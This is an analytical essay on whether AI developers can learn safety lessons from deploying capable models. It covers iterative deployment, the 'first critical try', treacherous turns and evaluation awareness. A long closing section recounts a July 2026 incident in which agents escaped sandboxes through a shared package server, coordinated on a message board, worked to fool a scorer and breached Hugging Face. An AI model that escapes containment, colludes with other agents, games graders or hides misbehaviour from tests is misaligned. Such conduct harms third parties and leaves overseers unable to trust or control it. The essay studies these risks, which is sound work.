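How long the work will take also matters. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees and says that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown. If he is right, the years before models became informative were too valuable to leave unused.

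### Premise 3: whether lessons carry over

OpenAI's statement of its safety principles, published by March 2025, explains iterative deployment by contrasting two views of progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all mental tasks as well as a person. On the "discontinuous" view, AGI arrives in a single jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. Developers can practise for that moment only by treating today's systems with more caution than their apparent power warrants. On the "continuous" view, AGI is one point in a series of ever more useful systems, and developers make each system safe by learning from the one before. OpenAI says it used to hold the discontinuous view and now holds the continuous one.

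This premise is in tension with premise 2. If the models of 2023 were bacteria, those of 2026 may also be bacteria compared with those of 2029. Amodei could answer that the decisive change has already happened, because models now act, deceive and cheat, and later models will do the same things more skilfully. That answer is plausible, but it depends on a prediction about later models.

The two premises are compatible if lessons carry over from one model to the next but fade over several generations. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of what developers learn from one model still holds for the next. After five generations, about 59% of the original lessons would still hold. If only half carried over each time, about 3% would. If lessons fade like this, developers would need to keep the steps between models small and recheck their old conclusions with each new model.

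In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He wasn't convinced that OpenAI's systems would change so little between releases.

OpenAI concedes that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. This caveat matters most when the training method changes, and OpenAI published it during such a change, as it moved to models that reason at length before they answer, which it described as a new paradigm. Anthropic's 2023 case for frontier research is also hard to reconcile with continuity, because it rested partly on the claim that large models differ in kind from small ones, sometimes through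 sudden and unpredictable changes. That claim is a good reason to study the largest models available, but it also casts doubt on whether the results will hold for larger ones.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects to the premise in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He counts GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, among the plausible cases of discontinuous progress. He worries most about a future jump in which safety methods stop working just as failures become far more dangerous. He thinks the two are likely to happen together, because each can help cause the other.

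Even if capability rises smoothly for years, a containment barrier could go from reliable to useless within one model generation. A model that passes each step of a 32-step attack 95% of the time completes the whole attack in about 19% of runs. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 72%. The change between two real models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, was sharper still on the Zero Energy range.

### Premise 4: whether there is time to correct mistakes

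Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and because they think its effects will depend on institutions as well as on the technology. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

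"AI as Normal Technology", by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, and both from the adoption of those products by people and firms. Each stage has its own speed limits. A laboratory may produce a much better model in months, but a hospital still has to buy a product built on it, train its staff and change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the transformative effects of AI to take decades. They present this as the median outcome, not a certainty, and reject scenarios of sudden "fast takeoff".

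If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have time to find many faults in AI systems while few organisations depend on those systems. They recommend that governments prioritise reducing uncertainty about AI and rely mainly on resilience to deal with catastrophic risks. Resilience means being able to limit damage and recover from it, for instance through backups and well-maintained defences. One advantage is that nobody has to predict exactly which system will fail or how. They warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

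Speed of adoption varies widely, however. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He thinks political institutions move far too slowly to keep up. Once people have adopted a product, a new version can reach them almost at once. ChatGPT took years to build its audience, but OpenAI rolled out the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in two days. OpenAI could also withdraw that version quickly because it ran on servers the company controlled, whereas a developer that lets people download a model can't recall the copies.

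A more serious objection is that agents can affect people who never adopted them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an evaluation, and Hugging Face hadn't chosen to use them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a swarm would spread by breaking into machines, so the slow pace of purchasing and staff training wouldn't slow it.

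Amodei's figure is a forecast, and the incident behind it did minimal economic damage. Defenders also have AI, and good security would limit a botnet whether a person or a model built it. The case for resilience therefore holds up fairly well against the objection, but the claim that there will be decades to adjust does not, at least for harm that an agent can cause without anyone's consent. OpenAI acknowledged that change could come faster in 2023, when it wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly.

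### Premise 5: whether developers apply the lessons

People disagree about what OpenAI has learned from its experience with GPT-2, a predecessor of GPT-3. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but held back the full version, citing the risk of malicious use. Critics called the concern overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released a partial version and, months later, the whole model. Mowshowitz says the feared harm didn't occur.

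In its 2025 statement, OpenAI attributed this caution to the discontinuous view, which it had since abandoned. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, rejected that account. According to Nolan, he replied that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, which was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He said none of the caution rested on a belief in sudden AGI. Brundage had been involved in the discussions about the release. He was also the first-listed author of OpenAI's 2022 report on misuse, so he wasn't objecting to learning from deployment.

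Mowshowitz worried about where the new account placed the burden of proof. It seemed to treat concerns as alarmist, so that OpenAI would keep releasing models unless somebody produced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. A harmless outcome doesn't show that the caution was a mistake, because nobody knew before the release what would happen. Mowshowitz argues that iterative deployment exists to test such fears while a developer can still switch the system off.

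The wording of OpenAI's passage on GPT-2 also varies. Mowshowitz quotes a version in which the discontinuous view leads to caution "disproportionate" to a system's apparent power. OpenAI's own page uses the phrase "outsized caution" and describes that caution as a source of safety lessons, which is more favorable to the people who made the decision.

Seven weeks after Brundage's criticism appeared in the press, OpenAI launched the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Testers had subjective doubts, but users rated the model favourably, and the company relied on the ratings. OpenAI later admitted that this was the wrong call and promised to give such doubts more weight. The episode supports Brundage's worry, since the launch went ahead for lack of stronger evidence against it. OpenAI also changed its rules within days of the failure, though this failure was easy to reverse and had embarrassed the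 company in public.

Competition makes it harder for developers to apply lessons that would reduce their profits. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that more powerful systems will often take longer to evaluate and align, at the expense of immediate profit. A company that takes the extra time risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Deployment can add to this pressure, leaving developers who release a system to learn from it with less time to apply what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks the release of ChatGPT mattered chiefly because it set off a surge of interest in AI and spending on it, and helped turn OpenAI into a product company.

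Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* mocks the promise of greater caution later by comparing it to an imagined ExxonMobil pledge to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

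Amodei replies that competition can also spread good practice, in what he calls a race to the top. He says that when new employees tell the firms they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those firms become much more interested in that practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that leading also speeds up the field.

Anthropic has since made some sacrifices. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, an Argentine news report, describes a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next flagship model and a trial rule that staff wait 14 days before using a new model to research the capabilities of the next. The company also says it moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and safety and fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Amodei said no security incident had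 prompted the delay. These are the company's own claims, but they describe real sacrifices that it made before a disaster forced it to.

Rival states may be harder to persuade than rival companies. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb the country's AI development. Premise 5 is therefore weakest for the lesson Amodei now draws from the evidence, that everyone should slow down.

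### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The weaker of the two conclusions the argument can support is that developers need feedback from capable systems to make their safety measures work. OpenAI has held this view since at least 2022 and Anthropic since at least 2023. Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, as long as developers use it partly to work out when to stop. He would let them be much bolder with closed deployment than with open deployment, because they have better options if something goes wrong. The weak conclusion therefore doesn't require a public release each time, and supervised use inside a company may provide enough feedback on containment.

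None of these companies or authors argues that all preparation is wasted until the feedback arrives. Amodei comes closest with his remark about bacteria, but he was explaining why a slowdown for alignment research made little sense in 2023. He didn't dismiss all earlier safety work, and he had been involved in research on AI's risks since 2016. OpenAI says that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* calls for quick and dramatic improvements in preparedness. Narayanan and Kapoor expect far slower change than either company, but the resilience they favour is also a form of preparation.

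The strong conclusion follows from the weak one only if we also assume that nothing developers build in advance will still be useful when capable systems arrive. Anthropic made a more modest claim in a 2023 essay, that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless". A detailed plan for aligning some future model may well be useless, but a log, an offline network or a working shutdown mechanism is much less likely to be.

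Developers also need some of this equipment to learn from feedback. OpenAI could correct GPT-4o within days because it was watching how people used the model and had an earlier version to restore. AISI had no live monitor on its July evaluation and learned of its agents' misbehaviour three days late.

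## The case that the decisive failure cannot be learned from

OpenAI could repair GPT-4o after its launch, but nobody would be able to repair anything if an AI system killed everyone or permanently took control away from people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky based an argument on this possibility in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin", published on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, expanded the case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which calls for a worldwide halt to large-scale AI development. Their premises are that some failure would be irreversible, that systems too weak to cause it are a poor guide to systems that could, and that a dangerous system may look safe until it acts.

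### The first critical try

Yudkowsky separates safe levels of ability from dangerous ones. A system is at a dangerous level if, for example, it could break onto the internet and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacked. Developers can make mistakes and learn from them while systems are at a safe level. He thinks a misaligned system at a dangerous level would kill everyone, so he calls the first attempt to run a system at that level the "first critical try."

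His standard for success is low. He would accept a powerful and useful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he doesn't ask for proof of safety or perfect agreement with human values. He expects that scientists with a hundred years and unlimited retries would solve the problem. But they won't get retries, and he doubts they will have that long. He estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, so even a very careful leader can't wait indefinitely.

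Most of this concerns alignment, but Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI essay that developers can rely on containing a badly aligned system only if it is relatively weak, because "the human operators are not secure systems". A system far more intelligent than its operators could influence them through whatever it gives them to read. He adds that if nobody reads its output, the system is safe but useless.

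This claim concerns systems well beyond human ability and has little bearing on whether a particular sandbox can hold GPT-6 Astra. A system can also be restricted and still be useful. One that can output only mathematical proofs, which a simple program then checks, has much less opportunity to persuade anyone than one that holds conversations. But the more useful a developer wants the system to be, the more channels it has to open, and most of those channels lead to people.

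Every dangerously capable system is a critical try, including those that come after the "first critical try." If each new generation carries a 5% risk of a fatal failure, the chance of surviving ten generations is about 60%. If developers learn enough from each success to halve the risk for the next generation, the chance of survival rises to about 90%, but the first generation still carries the full 5% risk.

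A review in Lawfare (2025) calls the central thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unproven. It names three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Some of the book's critics still accept that an irreversible failure is possible. Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, disputes much of the book in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In the discussion below it, he agrees that if AI models were deeply embedded in the world's infrastructure and all turned malicious at once, the damage could include human extinction, but he expects many smaller failures to come first.

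### Learning before the critical try

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered Yudkowsky within weeks in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. His first objection is to the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then, and he accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims.

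"AGI Ruin" doesn't make the second claim outright. It says that people can gather many kinds of information from weaker systems, though several of its later points suggest that this information would be of little use. Max Harms, who works at MIRI, gives a clearer version of the position in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), a reply to the journalist Clara Collier. In his reading, current alignment work is relevant but insufficient. He compares the situation to deflecting a newly discovered asteroid, where engineers would draw on everything they know about spacecraft but still get only one attempt.

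Christiano lists things researchers can already work on, including small-scale models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability that nobody yet meets, and open theoretical questions. He worries that nothing forces developers to do this work. In most fields, a product doesn't sell until its makers have solved the hard problems. But a company can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so it can't judge from commercial success whether it has solved it. Christiano concludes that having to get alignment right on the first critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder for science.

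If he is right, developers can get useful feedback early and still ignore it. He also doesn't think they should simply wait for it. He describes the prevailing plan as, roughly, learning about alignment if it turns out to be a real problem and improving the methods along the way. He would much prefer to start from a plan that looks, on paper, as though it could work.

### Why weaker systems may mislead

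Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a time "Before" a system could kill everyone and a time "After". Developers have to align the system Before, and the alignment has to last After. An online supplement to the book, which a participant reproduces in the discussion of Barak's review, illustrates the difficulty with a co-worker called Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. You test him by making him mock dictator of your town. The test doesn't show whether Bob would abuse power when he could gain from it, because he knows that the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up.

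A developer could try to fool a system into believing it had a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that this might work if the developer had a good enough theory of how the system thinks. But the developer would then depend on that theory, and its first full test comes when a system really has the chance.

"AGI Ruin" also makes a rough statistical argument. One problem that appears only in capable systems is that they deliberately look more aligned than they are. If we know nothing else, we might guess that this problem appears about as early as the average alignment problem. About half of all alignment problems would then first appear after systems had begun to deceive their developers. Researchers could try to produce the later problems ahead of time in the laboratory, but they would have to predict them all, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still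 worked on the real problems.

Christiano thinks this is misleading, because researchers can study deception in advance. Solving it would let them observe the other problems and work on them in turn, and if they fail to solve it, those problems hardly matter. His reply makes deception the problem to solve first, which is more practical than facing a list of problems of unknown size. But it doesn't show that anyone will know when they have solved deception. The guess that half the problems come later is based on ignorance, and a little evidence about when different problems appear would outweigh it.

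Yudkowsky and Christiano draw different lessons from humans, the only real example of an intelligent species they can argue from. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, yet people invented contraception once they became capable enough. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison because breeders, like AI developers, can watch the results and correct them. He suspects that humans carefully bred for friendliness would stay friendly across the present range of human behaviour, and that the breeding might fail only far beyond that range. His view is more hopeful than Yudkowsky's, but it still allows for failure at some level.

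### Gradual progress and sudden behaviour

Barak objects to the sharp division between Before and After. He argues that capabilities have grown continuously, with different skills passing human level at different times, so developers will have more than one chance. Collier made a similar point in her review of the book. The dispute here is over whether continuity removes the critical try.

Gradual progress can still end in a sudden disaster. Harms adds that a weaker system's failed takeover attempt might teach developers something useful, but it wouldn't give them experience with a system strong enough to succeed. On the other hand, a method can still work when conditions change. One participant in the discussion of Barak's review remarks that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires that the difference between Before and After break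 alignment methods, and showing that there is a difference doesn't prove that it would.

The same discussion gives an example of how smooth growth in ability might lead to an abrupt change in behaviour. An AI's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try as soon as it estimates that chance at 23%. For 22 days its developers see nothing wrong. A very cautious company might trick the system into overestimating its chances by five points. The system would then make its attempt on day 18, when its actual chance of success was 18%. The company would have run an 18% risk of catastrophe to get this warning, and would still have to work out how to stop the next system from trying at 23%.

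Barak answers that a misaligned AI would probably have goals besides world domination, and would reveal its misalignment while pursuing them. There would also be many copies, and if 1,000 copies each had an independent 0.5% chance of acting too early, the chance that at least one did so would be over 99%. But copies of one model share their training, so they may all reach the same conclusion and act more like one system than 1,000 independent ones. Barak also finds it implausible that a model would hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else.

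Whether developers get a useful warning depends on whether AI systems can reliably hide bad intentions before they can succeed at a takeover. If reliable hiding comes late, developers will catch and can study clumsy schemers that are nearly as capable as the dangerous ones. If it comes much earlier, they can catch only schemers far weaker than the ones they need to understand. The participant who sets out the pessimistic case adds that schemers near the threshold of being able to hide are hard to study because a treatment that seems to cure one may only have made it slightly better at hiding.

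Nobody knows whether failures that developers can learn from will come before a decisive one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, wrote that he expects progress to be fairly continuous but too fast for convenient warnings. He didn't expect to see an AI take over its developer's data centre, get caught and be shut down before another AI succeeded. If he did expect such cases, especially repeated ones, he would think developers had several chances to learn.

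### How a failure stays hidden

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the hidden failure its best-known name, the "treacherous turn", in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his account, an unfriendly AI cooperates while it is weak because it would lose a fight, and it becomes more cooperative as it grows more intelligent and understands its position better. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating without warning. Bostrom applied this to sandboxes. A developer might let an AI out of a sandbox only if it behaved well there, but a friendly AI and an unfriendly one would both have a reason to do so.

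He also imagined how experience could teach people the wrong lesson. In his scenario, people find for years that accidents with self-driving vehicles and military drones happen because the software isn't smart enough. They conclude that smarter AI is safer, which is true until they build a system smart enough to have a strategy.

The treacherous turn requires an AI that plans. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, showed in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that problems can stay hidden without such planning. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks humanity probably survives if this loop works for AI alignment, so research should focus on the cases where it fails. He mentions two familiar cases, a sudden leap in capability and deliberate deception, then describes several he considers more robust.

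Fixing problems can teach a system to hide them. For example, a software executive might pay developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. If the developers respond by no longer reporting errors, the dashboard improves while the product gets worse. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, has much the same effect. It removes the faults people notice and rewards those they overlook, even in weak models with no intention of deceiving anyone. The same thing can happen in containment. If a developer trains a model until the monitor stops raising alerts, the behaviour may be continuing in a form the monitor doesn't detect.

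Developers may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build at home. The generator works, and he publishes the plans without thinking to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Sometimes people wouldn't understand the danger even if they were warned. A medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder would see a strange ritual with dung and charcoal, and would have no easy way to check a warning that it will explode. Other harms take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm to people became clear only after decades of large-scale use.

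Wentworth takes his last mechanism from Christiano. Trial and error can show which arguments persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because votes are easy to count, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. An organisation that relies on trial and error will therefore get better at what it can measure, such as reducing reported crimes, and may lose sight of what it cares about, such as preventing crime.

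This last difficulty matters less for containment than for alignment. People disagree about what it means for an AI to serve them well, but whether a system has sent data out of a sandbox is a matter of fact that an intact network log can settle. A hidden flaw in a sandbox is much more like the bomb in the fusion design, because the log won't show data leaving by a route that nobody thought to record.

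Wentworth considers the objection that his argument proves too much, since companies hide problems all the time and humanity is still here. He replies that it was hard to wipe out humanity with twentieth-century capabilities. That explains why people survived, but they also discovered many hidden problems before the damage became unbearable. For example, OpenAI's ratings rewarded flattery in GPT-4o, much as Wentworth would have predicted, and early use made the problem clear within days. His mechanisms make learning slower and less reliable, but they stop it completely only when the first visible sign of the problem is also the disaster.

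### Between a working loop and a broken one

Harms took up this point in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025). He imagines Yunna, an AI equivalent to a thousand very clever people thinking at high speed. Her developers have trained her to accept correction and can read her thoughts, which are in ordinary language. They watch her for signs of trouble, set traps for her and control how many copies run. Harms asks whether a careful team could improve such a system step by step until it reliably accepted correction. He would consider the attempt reckless and expects it to fail, but unlike Wentworth, he isn't sure that it would.

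He groups Wentworth's mechanisms into three and gives each a rough chance of ruining the project: 25% for a leap in capability, 50% for deception and hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about the goal or how to measure it. If the three are independent, the project succeeds about 11% of the time. With the same estimates, that chance could be as high as 30% if the dangers tended to occur together, or as low as zero if they tended to occur separately. The numbers are guesses, but he uses them to describe a position that is left out when the only options are a working loop and a broken one.

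A reply below the essay, apparently by Wentworth, disputes the evidence such a team would rely on. Training can reward Yunna for reporting that she has searched her own mind for bad intentions, but it can't directly reward the search, and faking the report may be easier than searching. He thinks people who use an easily observed proxy for what they care about usually misunderstand how the two are connected, and would do better to ignore the proxy entirely.

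Harms compares Yunna to an algebra student. A correct answer might come from understanding, a memorised trick or a hidden device. A teacher can set harder questions, leave the room and ask for explanations, and each test the student passes makes understanding more likely. Wentworth's advice to ignore the evidence would be right only if students who were faking passed as often as students who understood. That assumption seems too strong for most tests, but Bostrom's argument implies something close to it for the one test that a deceiver would be trying to pass.

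Developers also have some influence over whether they can learn from failures. They can increase capability in smaller steps, keep a second barrier around the system, and take time to study each model before training the next. Theorists need smaller steps as much as experimenters do. A theorem about an idealised agent offers protection only if the real system resembles that agent, and no one can check this in advance on a superintelligence. A small step can still produce a dangerous system, but when that happens, the developer will have less to guess about.

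### Evidence that models notice tests

The treacherous turn was only a thought experiment for years, but researchers can now look for parts of it in real models. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI, published tests of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. They trained o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to consider written rules against such behaviour before it acted. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

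Some of the decline in covert behaviour may have come from models behaving better because they thought somebody was testing them. The models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised the situations as tests, and the researchers found evidence that this recognition itself reduced covert behaviour. In an experimental OpenAI training run, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

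These figures come from artificial situations and from models that OpenAI has since replaced. The measure relies on what a model writes in its reasoning, so it misses cases where the model recognises a test without saying so. A model may also mention a test without changing what it does. The study is good evidence that models recognise tests and that this can affect their behaviour, but it doesn't show that any model was waiting for a chance to seize power.

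In the discussion of Barak's review, one of the study's authors said he expects the rate of *observed* misbehaviour to fall to zero as models become more aware of their situation and go through more safety training. He warned that this will look like progress. Companies will also have commercial reasons to train directly against whatever misbehaviour they see, without fixing its cause.

Suppose that of 100 models, 80 are sound, 15 misbehave where testers can see it and 5 conceal their misbehaviour. The developer retrains the 15. Ten become sound, and five learn to conceal. Observed misbehaviour has fallen from 15% to zero, and the number of unsafe models has halved, from 20 to 10. But the number of models that conceal misbehaviour has doubled, from 5 to 10, and all of them pass the test. The retraining was worth doing, but the score of zero greatly overstates how safe the models are.

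### Ten thousand good trials

Suppose a model behaves well in 10,000 trials, and its developer can't tell how many it recognised as trials. If it recognised none, the rule of three puts its rate of misbehaviour in similar conditions below about 0.03%. If it recognised a fifth, and behaved well in those only because it recognised them, 8,000 informative trials remain and the bound rises only to about 0.04%. On the same assumption, if it recognised 99%, only 100 informative trials remain and the bound is 3%. If it recognised all of them, the trials put no bound on how often it misbehaves when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested.

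These figures assume that a model's chance of recognising a trial as a test doesn't depend on what is at stake, which may be too optimistic. Suppose 9,900 of the trials are routine office tasks and 100 offer the model a chance to disable its monitor. Those 100 are the most unusual, so they may be the easiest to recognise. The model could then recognise only 1% of the trials, and the results would still not show whether it would disable its monitor outside a test.

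A developer can also ask how good a concealer would have to be to produce such a record. The table starts from a 10% chance that the model is a concealer and assumes that a sound model never fails. A "slip" is a trial in which the concealer misbehaves and the testers notice.

| How often a concealer slips | Its chance of 10,000 clean trials | Chance that the model is a concealer after a clean record |
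|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 3.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 9.1% |
| Never | 100% | 10% |

So the trials almost rule out a clumsy concealer but provide almost no evidence against a very good one. This supports Barak on systems that still make mistakes, because hiding something 10,000 times in a row is difficult, and a widely used model has to do it far more often. It also supports Bostrom on the systems he had in mind, because with a perfect concealer the chance would still be 10% after a million more trials.

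The model's record of good behaviour in tests doesn't justify removing its other safeguards, which are there in case it behaved well only because it was being tested. The record doesn't show that the model is deceptive either, since a trustworthy model would produce the same one. The developer needs evidence that a deceptive model would find harder to fake than good behaviour. Interpretability might provide some, and so might records of ordinary work in which the model had no reason to suspect a test. A barrier that works without the model's cooperation is useful whether or not the model is deceptive. But if the only evidence for the barrier is that this model never got through it, the same doubt applies, because a deceptive model might have found a way out and not used it.

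Waiting for a more capable model doesn't remove the doubt about whether a model that stayed contained in a test was trying to escape. A more capable model may find more flaws in a sandbox when it tries, but it may also be better at recognising tests and deciding when to try. A developer could be certain that a system capable of takeover believed its opportunity was real by giving it a real one, but that would be the critical try, where a failure leaves no chance to learn from it.

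## What the containment failures of 2026 taught

In July 2026, OpenAI's models had a real but unintended opportunity to escape. They broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems, and people were still able to study the incident afterwards. It is therefore evidence on both positions. We can check whether people learned anything from it that they could not have learned earlier, and whether the feedback came too late to use.

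### Notes on a package server

OpenAI kept many of its agents off the internet, but they still had to install software. They got it from Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran inside its research network and that could reach the internet. Agents in separate sandboxes used it with the same login details. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, this arrangement began to fail in May.

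On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open. It tried to get online through Artifactory and failed, but wrote a file there while trying. Four days later, an agent that lacked a data file left a note on Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, helped by information from the board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around the same time.

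On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of Artifactory while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software weaknesses. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop.

The agents kept going until they overloaded the service, which went down late on 4 July. Responders then found the administrator-level break-in. They took Artifactory offline, blocked the flaw behind the break-in and removed the shared login from new work. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board, though the leaders of the response weren't aware of it. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July.

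### The attack on Hugging Face

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices working out what the agents did next and why. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym in separate sandboxes. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those that had accidentally been given impossible tasks. They set up a new message board and within hours had worked out how to produce the secret string that counted as a correct answer. But they believed an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating, so hundreds of them worked together on ways to fool it.

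The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that project. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs there, to learn how the scorer worked. Early accounts, including Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, said the models were trying to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues think this was a lesser aim than understanding the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that none of this improved the agents' scores.

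On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed online, and shared them on the board. The next day, agents made Hugging Face's servers disclose internal secrets and then run the agents' commands. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of connected machines. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

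By then they had run code on dozens of servers, collected passwords and keys for several internal systems and copied four private code repositories. They had also copied some private data and posted part of it publicly. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers. The harm was small compared with the access the agents had. With administrator-level control, they could have done much more damage if they had been trying to.

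The published numbers differ mostly because they are counts of different things. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face's figure of more than 17,000 is the number of events in its log of the attack.

The number of other victims also depends on what counts as hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that the models had hacked four other services. OpenAI's technical report describes the models exploiting only one service besides Hugging Face and using exposed credentials elsewhere. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later described limited use of four accounts on outside services.

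The dates mostly fit together. Hugging Face's later timeline, as Dubach summarises it, starts on 9 July because agents took over a third party's sandbox two days before they entered Hugging Face. The 30 hours that Business Today reported between escape and breach seem to run from the night of 9 July, when an agent with full control of its sandbox's host machine bypassed the network controls. By then, agents had been getting online through Artifactory for almost two days. The remaining conflict is that Hugging Face puts the first command with full control of the third party's sandbox at 04:01 UTC on 9 July, while OpenAI puts its first confirmed case at 11:34.

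### The victim noticed first

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, using AI to separate real warnings from routine noise in its security data, but it didn't know who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the company had reported the attack to law enforcement by the time it disclosed the breach on 16 July.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert inside OpenAI pointed to agents breaking into the company's research systems. Nothing yet linked them to Hugging Face. Investigators found the link on 20 July, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI announced the link on 21 July.

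The agents had been online for more than 11 days before OpenAI began stopping the tests, and Hugging Face had shut them out six days before OpenAI's alert. Stopping the model completely took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. They later found another saved version, which they shut down on 29 July.

### Which protections failed

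The isolation failed because the sandboxes could reach a service that had access to the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked an agent on 9 July, but the agent got around them through the same service. The agents could also communicate with each other because Artifactory wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate.

OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident, which is the best evidence from July for the first position. The earlier tests were unlikely to expose flaws that only persistent, skilled agents would find, so OpenAI could infer little from the clean result about how the sandbox would hold up against such agents.

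Monitoring failed because OpenAI hadn't applied its AI monitors to these evaluations, although it already used AI to monitor the reasoning of models in many frontier training runs and in most internal coding work. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system with hindsight from this incident, so detecting the same incident is weaker evidence that the system works than detecting a new one would be.

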